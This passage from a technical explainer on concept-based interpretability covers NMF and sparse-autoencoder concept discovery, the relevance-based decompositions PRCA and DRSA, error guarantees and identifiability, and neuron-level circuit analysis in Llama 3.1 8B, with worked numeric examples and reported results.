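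A good reconstruction can still leave out something that affects the model's output. Suppose the activations are $(5, 1)$ and the class weights are $(0, 10)$, so the class score is 10. Rebuilding the activations as $(5, 0)$ gives an error of 1 but reduces the score to 0, while rebuilding them as $(3, 1)$ gives a larger error of 2 but keeps the score at 10.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore add a second term to NMF:

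$$\min_{Z,V \ge 0}\; \tfrac12 \lVert A - ZV \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the class probabilities computed from the rebuilt activations, $q$, are from the original probabilities, $p$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal. The weight $\lambda$ sets how important it is to match them.

On ten ImageNet classes with ResNet-34, the KL divergence was 0.359 for ICE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE. The order was reversed for reconstruction error, which was 0.296 for ICE, 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE, so a closer reconstruction can preserve the predictions less well. FACE had a much larger advantage over CRAFT on a four-class version of CelebA, where its divergence was 0.021 and CRAFT's was 0.110.

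The extra term probably did not produce the ImageNet result. When Bhusal and colleagues varied its weight $\lambda$ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every value they report from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$, and higher at every value from 0.1 upwards. Their main ImageNet experiments used $10^{-5}$, which apparently affected the divergence no more than a weight of practically zero. The improvement over CRAFT may instead have come from the starting point or the optimiser. The term could have mattered on CelebA, where they used a weight of $10^5$.

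FACE's evaluation uses two scores, concept deletion and concept insertion. Deletion sets the strength of the most important concept to zero, then the two most important, and so on, and records the model's accuracy on the rebuilt activations each time. Insertion starts with every strength at zero and restores the concepts in the same order. With $\mathrm{acc}_k$ for the accuracy after $k$ steps,

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{k=1}^{r}(\mathrm{acc}_0 - \mathrm{acc}_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{r}\int_0^r \mathrm{acc}_k\, dk$$

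Higher is better for both, although lower is better in CRAFT's own deletion curves because they plot the class score. Suppose a method finds four concepts, and removing them one by one lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The deletion score is $(0.6 + 0.8 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.68$.

These formulas can't give a score of 1. With 25 concepts, the highest possible deletion score is $25/26$, or about 0.96. If the model gets everything wrong when all the strengths are zero, the highest insertion score is 0.98, because the curve needs one step to rise.

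A more serious problem is that a method could get the maximum on both scores by putting all the evidence for a class into one component. Removing that component would destroy the prediction and restoring it would bring the prediction back, but the explanation wouldn't have separated the evidence into concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* raises the same objection to its own test, which removes concepts from the image. High scores show that the top-ranked components matter to the prediction, but not that they are distinct concepts.

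### More features than neurons

NMF usually uses far fewer directions than the layer has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually learns more directions than there are neurons, to allow for superposition, and uses only a few of these features for each input. It computes the strengths and the reconstruction as

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top a + \beta_i), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i z_i v_i + \beta_0$$

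The vector $e_i$ detects feature $i$, and $v_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both, along with the biases, to make $\hat a$ close to $a$. A common version also adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_i z_i$, which pushes most strengths to zero.

The penalty is necessary because, with more features than neurons, many combinations give the same reconstruction. Take two neurons with activations $(3, 3)$ and three features of length one: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The first two can rebuild the activations with strengths of 3 and 3, for a total of 6. The diagonal feature can do it alone with a strength of about 4.24, so using it gives a lower penalty. Using the diagonal feature is correct if the two neurons usually fire together because of one concept, but the penalty may also merge two independent concepts that often happen to appear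 together.

The relevance of an SAE feature is $z_i (v_i^\top c)$, as it is for an NMF direction. The explanation also needs terms for the bias $\beta_0$ and the reconstruction error. That error can matter, as the SAEs' loss of accuracy in the DUNE comparison showed.

SAEs are also convenient to apply, because one pass through the encoder gives the strengths for a new input, whereas NMF requires solving a small optimisation problem. An SAE can learn one set of directions for all classes, while ICE, CRAFT and FACE fit a separate set to each. SAEs have become especially common in work on language models.

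### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

Kůr and colleagues give a common set of guarantees for these methods. They define four errors as root-mean-square averages over a dataset:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the model's outputs on the two.
- The completeness error is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting the model's output from the concept strengths alone.
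- The attribution error is the difference between the model's score and the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a baseline.

Completeness, fidelity and reconstruction are related by

$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network is one way to predict the output from the strengths, and the best way can't be worse. The second follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the activations. For a class logit that is linear in the activations, $L$ is the length of the class weight vector. With the weights $(1, 1, -2)$, that is $\sqrt6$, or about 2.45, so a reconstruction error of 0.1 in the averaged activations can't change the logit by more than about 0.245.

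The guarantee for the components themselves is

$$\text{attribution error} \le \text{fidelity error} + \text{additivity error}$$

Additivity error is the difference between the model's output on the rebuilt activations and the baseline plus the sum of the concepts' contributions. It is zero whenever that output is a linear function of the concept strengths plus a constant, as in ICE. In this case, adding a concept to an empty representation, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its strength by the gradient all give the same contribution.

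The three rules can disagree if a nonlinear step comes after the concepts. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ and both strengths are 1, so the output is 1. Adding either concept alone gives 0, for a total of 0. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, for a total of 2, and the gradient rule also gives a total of 2. Even with a perfect reconstruction, each rule's total would differ from the output by 1.

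Kůr and colleagues measured how tight the bounds are on a ResNet-50, using PCA, NMF, clustering and two kinds of autoencoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last convolutional stage. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the model's output, and at the convolutional stage errors at different positions also partly cancelled. Because the bound overestimates the fidelity error so much, it is better to measure the error directly, which only requires running the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations.

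The fidelity error was a good guide to completeness. Training new functions to predict the outputs from the strengths reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the strengths held little information that the reconstruction had not used.

With a nonlinear decoder, the attribution bound was too loose to be useful. It depends on how sharply the output's slope can change, and in one setting it allowed an error of 1,726 when the actual error was about 4. The SAEs in this study had at most 50 features for 2,048 neurons, so these measurements don't show how tight the bounds are for SAEs of the usual size.

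### Why the answer may not be unique

Different sets of concepts can reconstruct the same activations perfectly. For example, NMF can rebuild three patches with activations $(3, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$ exactly from the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, or from $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. If the context vector for the middle patch is $(2, -1)$, the first pair of directions gives components of 4 and −2, and the second gives 2.5 and −0.5. In both cases, the components add up to 2 with no residual.

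The earlier $3 \times 3$ example doesn't have this problem. Its first two patches each contain a single concept, and any other pair of directions that could rebuild both patches would need a negative entry. Images that show concepts separately are therefore useful. If a ball never appears without a court, NMF may be unable to separate the ball direction from the court direction.

In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) study which assumptions would make the concepts recoverable. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and ask when two different accounts of the concepts could produce the same distribution of activations.

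One of their examples amounts to a neuron that is on for half of all images. The concept might be present in half the images and always turn the neuron on, or it might be present in three quarters of them and turn the neuron on two thirds of the time. Both accounts predict exactly the same data, so more images of the same kind would never show which is right. But when the neuron is off, the concept is absent under the first account and has a 50% chance of being present under the second.

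Their main theorem reduces the problem to comparing two sets of changes to the concepts. One set contains the changes compatible with the assumptions about how concepts are distributed, and the other contains those compatible with the assumptions about how concepts produce activations. The changes that belong to both sets are the ones the data can't rule out.

If the concepts are independent, follow standard normal distributions, and combine linearly, the data can't identify their directions. Rotating the concepts leaves their distribution the same, and a linear model can absorb the rotation, as it can any reversible linear change. As the two-neuron example with scores of 6 and −1 showed, a rotation can completely change an explanation. Independent component analysis avoids this by assuming that at most one of the concepts is normally distributed. The concepts can then only be reordered,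 rescaled, or flipped in sign, which doesn't affect how the score splits.

Every discovery method makes assumptions about how concepts combine, often unstated. NMF assumes that concepts only add, and an SAE assumes that few are active at once. Reconstruction error can be low even when the assumption is wrong for a given network.

The ambiguity also appears in practice. Squires and Ravikumar cite two 2025 studies, by Leask and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose, as evidence that the same kind of SAE can learn very different features from the same data when only the random seed changes. FACE is also sensitive to its starting point. For the ImageNet class "golf", a random start gave a deletion score of 0.39, while a start calculated from the main patterns in the activations gave 0.92. The calculated start also made the directions more stable across subsets of the data.

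A fixed starting point makes the result repeatable, but the result may still be arbitrary. Training several times from different seeds and comparing the features is more informative. A feature that appears in every run is a better candidate for a concept than one that appears once, though all the runs could still share a wrong assumption.

### Fixing the names before finding the directions

Someone still has to name the components, and the same numbered component may highlight a guitar's body in one image and its fretboard in another. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the method in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, chooses the names first:

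1. A language model lists 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" or "whiskers" for a cat. The list can't include the class name.
2. For each position in a grid over the image, LAD draws a small red circle there and uses CLIP to compare the marked image with each description. This produces a map of similarity scores for every description.
3. LAD uses these maps as the strengths $Z$ and keeps them fixed. It then finds the non-negative directions $V$ that best rebuild the classifier's activations.
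4. For a new image, it keeps the directions fixed and calculates the strengths from the classifier's activations, without using CLIP.

For the class "basketball", the resulting components included "crowd in the background", "court floor line" and "player shoes".

The study compared LAD with three NMF methods on 500 ImageNet classes, using ResNet34 and the same number of concepts for each. Accuracy here means how often the model predicts the same class from the rebuilt activations as from the original ones.

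| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.998 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.976 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.997 |

LAD had the best insertion score and FACE the best deletion score, and the same was true for scene classification. FACE may do better on deletion because it can use any direction that affects the prediction, including ones nobody could name. The insertion scores are hard to compare because they can't exceed 0.98 under FACE's formula. Most of the rise in LAD's insertion score, from 0.941 with 10 concepts to 0.992 with 100, is due to the highest possible score rising from 0.95 to 0.995.

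An ablation removed the language anchor by learning the strengths as well as the directions. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 and insertion fell only to 0.942, but deletion dropped to 0.507. The study concludes that language steers the method towards directions that the classifier uses. The result shows that fixing the maps made a large difference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because the ablation also gave the method much more freedom to fit the activations. A useful control would be to fix maps made from irrelevant descriptions, such as guitar parts for pictures of salamanders, and see whether deletion stayed high.

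LAD also reports each named concept's share of the reconstruction as a percentage, calculated from the sizes of the concept's strengths and direction. A concept can have a large share without raising the class score. To find out whether it raised the score, the user would need to multiply its strengths by $v_i^\top c$, as for any other reconstruction method.

Fixing the names doesn't guarantee that they stay accurate either. For skin lesions, components with names such as "fluid filled" mostly highlighted the lesion's border and the skin around it, although the colour and texture inside matter most for diagnosis. LAD's deletion score was only 0.418 for skin lesions, compared with 0.954 for photographs of the retina. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. A patch of an image can't show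 that an animal is cold blooded, so the vocabulary was at least part of the problem.

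## Finding components without labels by maximising relevance

A pattern can account for most of the activity in a layer without affecting the class score. PCA, NMF and autoencoders would tend to keep such a pattern, because leaving it out would make the reconstruction much worse. Chormai and colleagues raise this objection to methods that use only activations. They search instead for directions with high relevance, which takes the model's response into account.

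Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two image patches produce the activations $(4, 1)$ and $(4, 3)$. The context vector is $(0, 2)$ for both patches, so the model responds only to neuron 2. The patches have relevances of 2 and 6, with an average of 4, and all of it comes from neuron 2. Neuron 1 has the larger activations, though, so the first PCA direction is about $(0.89, 0.47)$, which points mostly towards the neuron that the model ignores. (This is uncentred PCA, which doesn't subtract the average activation first. A neuron that is always strongly active therefore counts even if it never varies.)

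### The direction with the most relevance

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the direction, or the subspace of a chosen size, that has the highest average relevance for a class. For a single direction $u$ of length one, the average relevance is

$$\mathbb{E}[(u^\top a)(u^\top c)] = u^\top\, \mathbb{E}[a c^\top]\, u = \tfrac12\, u^\top \Sigma\, u, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c a^\top]$$

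The last step holds because $u^\top a c^\top u$ and $u^\top c a^\top u$ are the same number. To maximise this with the length of $u$ fixed at one, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative to zero. The result is

$$\Sigma u = \lambda u$$

so $u$ must be an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Its average relevance is $\lambda / 2$, and the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For a subspace with $d$ dimensions, PRCA takes the top $d$ eigenvectors. A standard linear algebra routine finds them directly, without a starting point or a training loop.

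In the example, the average activation is $(4, 2)$ and the context vector is always $(0, 2)$, which gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ 8 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are about 12.94 and −4.94. The top eigenvector is about $(0.53, 0.85)$ and has an average relevance of 6.47, while the other direction has −2.47, for a total of 4. The first PCA direction has a relevance of 4.16, which leaves −0.16 for the rest.

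PCA uses the matrix $\mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$ where PRCA uses $\Sigma$. If the context vector equals the activation vector, $\Sigma$ is twice the PCA matrix, so the two methods find the same directions.

### How a component can exceed the total

One component's relevance (6.47) can exceed that of the whole prediction (4) because $\Sigma$, unlike the PCA matrix, can have negative eigenvalues. PRCA's first directions capture the positive part of the relevance, and the others capture the negative part. As the user adds directions, the subspace's relevance rises until the positive eigenvalues run out, then falls to the total.

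When the context vector is the same for every patch, the best direction lies halfway between the average activation and the context vector. Writing $\bar a$ for the average activation, its relevance is

$$\tfrac12\left(\bar a^\top c + \lVert \bar a \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert\right)$$

This is never less than the total, $\bar a^\top c$. It is positive even when $\bar a$ and $c$ are perpendicular, where the total is zero and the residual exactly cancels the component. A large PRCA component is therefore weak evidence that the model's total support for the class is large.

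The PRCA direction in the example also gives neuron 1 a weight of 0.53, even though the model doesn't respond to it. With the basic LRP rule, the component sends an average relevance of 3.58 to neuron 1, and the residual sends −3.58. The component's heatmap would highlight pixels that activate neuron 1, and a user would have to look at the residual's heatmap to see that those pixels had no net effect. PRCA favours directions the model responds to, but it gives neuron 1 zero weight only if $\mathbb{E}[a_1 c_2]$ is zero.

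Chormai and colleagues measured the relevance of a single direction on 50 ImageNet classes:

| | VGG16, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 11.47 | 6.57 | 17.22 |
| First PRCA direction | 13.63 | 11.29 | 44.69 |
| First PCA direction | 1.81 | −2.22 | 21.81 |
| Most relevant single channel | 0.97 | 0.30 | 1.11 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

PRCA was bound to do well here because it maximises the quantity in the table. PCA's −2.22 on NFNet-F0 is more interesting because it means the strongest pattern in the activations was, on average, evidence against the class. With Shapley values, the PRCA component was 2.6 times the total, leaving a residual of −27.47, so reading the component without the residual would be seriously misleading.

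### Testing the PRCA direction

Patch-flipping is a fairer test because PRCA doesn't optimise for it. On VGG16 with LRP, Chormai and colleagues removed image patches in the order given by the heatmap of a single direction. PRCA scored 5.36 (lower is better), compared with 7.92 for PCA, 7.67 for the most relevant channel and 9.28 for a random direction. The ordinary heatmap, which uses all 512 dimensions, scored 5.97, so PRCA's single direction ranked the patches better than the full explanation did, perhaps because much of the negative relevance had gone into the residual.

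These results support the objection to PCA, but other evidence suggests that networks respond to high-variance directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) proposes another label-free method that uses the model's response. It clusters the activation vectors by direction and trains a detector for each cluster. An extra training term encourages the network's prediction to become uncertain when the detectors' outputs for a patch are inconclusive.

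They compared their directions with those from PCA and NMF by moving the activations along each direction and measuring how the class probabilities changed. In most of their tests, the more interpretable directions had slightly less influence on the output. On a ResNet50 trained to recognise actions in videos, PCA had an influence score of 0.88, against about 0.85 for their method, but PCA's detectors were much harder to interpret, with a precision of about 0.16 against more than 0.7. VGG16 was the exception, where their method had more influence than PCA, at about 0.91 against 0.87.

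The two sets of results are compatible. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the less interpretable directions affect many classes at once, whereas an interpretable one may matter to only a few. A direction could easily influence hundreds of classes and still count against the one the user wants to explain. Their scores also cover hundreds or thousands of directions per network, so they provide little evidence about the first PCA direction in particular. Variance is a poor guide to what supports a given class, though it would be wrong to claim that models generally ignore high-variance directions.

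### Manipulated heatmaps

PRCA may also help with heatmaps' known vulnerability to manipulation. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small to see can make its heatmap resemble an unrelated one while barely changing the model's output. Chormai and colleagues repeated the attack on 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers, using VGG16 and LRP. For each photograph, the target was the heatmap of a random image from another class, rescaled to have the same total relevance as the original heatmap. They then split the manipulated heatmaps using a PRCA direction learned from 500 ordinary training images of the breed.

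The complete manipulated heatmaps were closer to the target than to the original, so the attack had worked. But the part of them that came through the first PRCA direction was still closer to the original.

The main finding is that the component was stable. The residual looked like the target in its positive regions and like an inverted copy of the original in its negative regions. This follows from conservation, because if the whole looks like the target and the component looks like the original, the residual must be roughly the target minus the original.

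That stability faded as more directions were added, and the PRCA heatmap came to resemble the target. The test covered one class in one network, and the attack was designed to manipulate the ordinary heatmap. An attacker who knew about the PRCA direction could try to manipulate its heatmap too.

### Splitting the relevance into several components

PRCA separates the most relevant subspace from everything else, but it doesn't separate the ball from the court. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), the method behind the four basketball heatmaps, divides the whole activation space into $K$ subspaces. For subspace $k$ and data point $n$, it starts from the positive part of the relevance:

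$$R^+_{kn} = \max\left(0,\; (U_k^\top a_n)^\top (U_k^\top c_n)\right)$$

Each data point is one position in one image, so the search can separate concepts that appear in different parts of the same photograph. DRSA then looks for the orthogonal matrix $U$ that maximises

$$\left[\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sqrt{M_k}\,\right]^2, \qquad M_k = \sqrt{\frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(R^+_{kn}\right)^2}$$

$M_k$ acts as a soft maximum over the data points. Squaring gives extra weight to large values, so a subspace scores higher with high relevance on a few patches than with moderate relevance on all of them. The outer average acts as a soft minimum over the subspaces. Because of the square root, raising a weak subspace's value helps more than raising a strong one's by the same amount, so the search is less likely to concentrate all the relevance in one component.

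Here are four ways to split two patches that each have a relevance of 4:

| Split | Component 1 on the two patches | Component 2 on the two patches | DRSA objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component takes everything | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Both components share each patch | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.00 |
| Each component takes one patch | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.83 |
| Each takes one patch, with cancellation | 6, −2 | −2, 6 | 4.24 |

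DRSA correctly scores the third split above the first two, but it scores the fourth higher still because it sets negative values to zero. Like PRCA, it can therefore raise the score by inflating a positive component and letting another component cancel the excess. The fourth split is impossible only when the model's response rules out negative components, for example when every context vector is a positive multiple of its activation vector.

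The cut-off also means DRSA doesn't search for concepts that count against the class. Negative relevance still appears in the finished explanation, but DRSA doesn't optimise how it is split among the subspaces.

DRSA is related to independent component analysis (ICA) in much the same way as PRCA is to PCA. Suppose that each context vector equals its activation vector, every subspace has one dimension, and the activations have been rescaled to have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation. If the outer average also uses squares in place of square roots, maximising the objective is equivalent to maximising

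$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[(u_k^\top a)^4\right]$$

With the variance fixed, this amounts to a standard form of ICA that maximises kurtosis, which is high when a component is usually close to zero and occasionally very large. The rescaling keeps any one component from dominating, so ICA doesn't need the soft minimum. DRSA needs it because its activations haven't been rescaled in this way.

### Running the search

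DRSA has no direct solution like PRCA's, so it searches step by step. It starts from a random orthogonal matrix and changes $U$ slightly in the direction that raises the objective most. This usually leaves the columns no longer perpendicular, so it corrects them with

$$U \leftarrow U (U^\top U)^{-1/2}$$

and repeats. The correction moves $U$ to the nearest orthogonal matrix. For example, it turns the columns $(1, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, moving both by the same amount.

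Chormai and colleagues used this recipe for each class:

1. Pick 500 random training images of the class, and record the activation and context vectors at 20 random positions in each. This gives 10,000 pairs.
2. Divide all the activations by their root-mean-square size, and do the same for the context vectors. This makes the search more stable without changing which $U$ is best, because it multiplies every relevance by the same constant.
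3. Run 5,000 iterations from each of three random starting matrices.
4. Keep the run with the highest objective, and sort its subspaces by average relevance.

On one graphics card, the search took about 10 minutes for the 512 channels of VGG16 and an hour for the 1,536 channels of NFNet-F0. The user can then explain any number of images of the class with the same $U$.

When Chormai and colleagues replaced the context vector with the activation vector, separability on VGG16 with LRP fell from 7.24 to 5.03, compared with 2.16 for random subspaces. The activations alone therefore gave a reasonable split, and including the model's response improved it.

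### What separates six kinds of butterfly

Chormai and colleagues also applied DRSA to several classes at once, to see what people could learn from a good classifier about how butterflies differ. They chose NFNet-F0, their most accurate network, and took 125 training images from each of six ImageNet butterfly classes: admiral, ringlet, monarch, cabbage, sulphur and lycaenid. With a single search, they divided an early stage of the network into eight subspaces shared by all six classes.

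They then matched subspaces to classes. A subspace counted as specific to a class if the 75th percentile of its relevance within that class was above the 85th percentile for all butterflies. In other words, over a quarter of the class's images had to exceed a level that only 15% of all images exceeded. This rule allows for concepts visible in only some photographs, such as a pattern on the underside of a wing.

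The rule gave ten matches, with six subspaces matching one class each and the other two matching two classes each. One shared subspace responded to yellow surfaces on ringlets and sulphurs, and the other to white dots on monarchs and admirals. Another subspace responded to the monarch's orange and black wing texture, and another to the admiral's orange markings. The explanation therefore shows what monarchs and admirals have in common and how they differ, which would be hard to see from a separate heatmap for each photograph.

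The matches are not conclusive. The rule compares classes with each other, so a subspace that contributes little to a class's score can still match that class. The descriptions of the patterns also came from looking at heatmaps of selected images. A stronger test would be to change the white dots in a photograph and check whether the monarch and admiral scores both fall.

### Choices that remain

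The user still has to choose $K$. DRSA has no separate residual for whatever doesn't fit, because the subspaces together fill the whole activation space. For zebras, Chormai and colleagues describe the four components as the body, the legs, the top part of the body and "other features". The last looks like a residual with the same number of dimensions as the others.

DRSA's search is non-convex, so the result can depend on the starting point, as with NMF. Keeping the best of three runs can improve the objective value, but the user would have to compare all three to see whether they agree. PRCA avoids this problem because the same data always give the same directions unless two eigenvalues are equal.

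Fitting each class separately is another drawback. A "leg" component for zebras has no connection to a "leg" component for horses, even if the network uses the same features for both. At ten minutes per class, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at one layer of VGG16 would take about a week on the same graphics card. The butterfly study shows that a few related classes can share a search, but a thousand classes would probably need far more components.

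A newer method called CODEC handles all the classes together. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions of neurons instead of their activations. They ran 50,000 images through a ResNet-50 and used Integrated Gradients to find how much each channel contributed to the top class's logit. They then trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the positive contributions. Each learned feature, or mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together. Training took three to seven minutes per layer.

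In the two-neuron example, the contributions are $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 6)$, so CODEC would leave out neuron 1 however active it is, whereas PRCA gives it a weight of 0.53. But CODEC reconstructs the contributions only approximately, explaining about 85% of their variance on average, and its modes leave out evidence against the class.

Melander and colleagues found that these modes matched ImageNet classes better than modes learned from activations, particularly in the middle layers. Some of that advantage probably arises because the contributions refer to the class the network predicted and so already carry information about it. Their ablation results are more convincing. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, destroying accuracy on a class required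 removing fewer channels when they were chosen by contribution than by activation.

They also report nearly identical results across random seeds, which would be a clear improvement on ordinary sparse autoencoders. But they summed all the modes related to a class before comparing runs, so the totals could agree even if the individual modes differed. A user who wants separate components needs the individual modes to be stable.

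These methods produce components without names. Doumanoglou and colleagues name theirs afterwards with Network Dissection, so they still need labelled images. Chormai and colleagues look at example images instead. To choose them, they draw 1,000 random sets of images from a class and keep the set with the highest DRSA objective, which favours images in which all the components are clearly visible. The basketball photograph was chosen this way, so a typical photograph of the sport may not split as neatly into court, outfits, faces and ball.

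Even with good examples, the names can vary. Elsewhere in the same study, Chormai and colleagues describe the zebra evidence in terms of the animal's shape, texture and surroundings, which is quite different from the list of body parts.

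## Choosing the units for explaining a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a logit for every token that could come next. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". An explanation can divide a single logit among the model's internal units, but it is usually more useful to divide the difference between the two logits, because anything that raises both equally cancels out, leaving the evidence that the subject is plural.

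Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP first computes 14,336 activations. A matrix called the down-projection then turns these into the 4,096 outputs that the layer adds to the residual stream. A "neuron" could therefore mean one of the 14,336 activations or one of the 4,096 outputs, and the choice makes a large difference.

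### Scoring the units

*RelP* uses the familiar product of activation and context value. When sentences come in pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", the change in activation between the two takes the place of the activation:

$$R_v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, c_v$$

$v(x)$ is the unit's activation on the original sentence, and $v(x')$ is its activation on the altered sentence. The context value $c_v$ is the gradient of the logit difference, modified as in LRP. If there is no altered sentence, $v(x')$ is zero.

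The modified gradient treats the attention weights and a few other nonlinear factors as constants. Llama's MLP needs one more correction because it multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. If the numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. The "half rule" halves both amounts, which restores conservation by making the total 6.

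The most direct way to check such scores is activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its value from the other sentence and reruns the model. This is slow because every unit needs its own run. *RelP* compared its scores with patching results on 100 pairs of sentences about one person giving an object to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, versus 0.006 for the ordinary gradient.

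### Testing a circuit

A circuit is a small set of units that is supposed to produce a behaviour. To test one, researchers set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation over a dataset and measure the logit difference again. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the units in circuit $C$ keep their real activations. Similarly, $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the value when every unit takes its average, and $m(\overline{C})$ the value when only the circuit's own units do. Then

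$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness here is unrelated to conservation. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every unit takes its average value. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. If the rest of the model gives 1.4, the circuit's completeness is $0.4/4 = 0.1$.

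Both tests are necessary because a network may have redundant units. If two units carry the same signal and either one is enough, a circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But removing that unit from the network changes nothing, so completeness is also 1, a sign that the circuit has left something out.

### Neurons before and after the down-projection

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these tests to compare neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B four types of sentence, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, they scored the units on 300 sentence pairs, built circuits from the highest-scoring units, and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. They counted each neuron as a separate unit at each token.

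With Integrated Gradients, circuits built on MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits with similar scores built on MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP removed this remaining size difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for Integrated Gradients.

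The hundredfold difference probably arises because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which gives the activation axes a special role that the output axes lack. Rotating the activations would change what the network computes. But an engineer could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the surrounding weights, and get a model that behaves identically. The 4,096 output coordinates are therefore largely arbitrary, and each neuron's effect spreads over many of them. For example, if a neuron contributes 8 to the logit difference by writing equally to four outputs, a circuit must include all four to keep that neuron's full contribution.

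Arora and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but their scores fit it. The MLP activations had more extreme scores than the other kinds of neuron, so it took fewer of them to reach the same total. The high-scoring activations were also spread across the model's layers, while the high-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

The comparison favoured SAEs in one respect, because an SAE circuit could include the reconstruction error as a unit even though nobody can interpret that error. In two Gemma 2 models, MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and did about as well as SAE features. But subject-verb agreement is an unusually tidy task, and neurons may happen to represent grammatical number well.

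Some of the neurons were easy to recognise. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages, in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Middle-layer neurons at the subject and the preposition after it mostly encoded the noun's number, while late-layer neurons at the last word encoded the verb's number. The automatic descriptions were less helpful. The one for the plural-noun neuron began "words indicating qualities or categories".

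The connections between neurons are much harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", a model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely answers. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups in a different model in 2025, using learned features instead of neurons.

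The groups could have been a product of the selection, so Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a constant and checked how the model's answer changed. The top answer changed as expected for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

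This is good evidence that the model takes an intermediate step through Texas and that some neurons have a specific role in that step. It is weaker evidence that neurons make a readable explanation, because the researchers set aside 234 of the 257 neurons. They had also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset.

### What SAE features gain and lose

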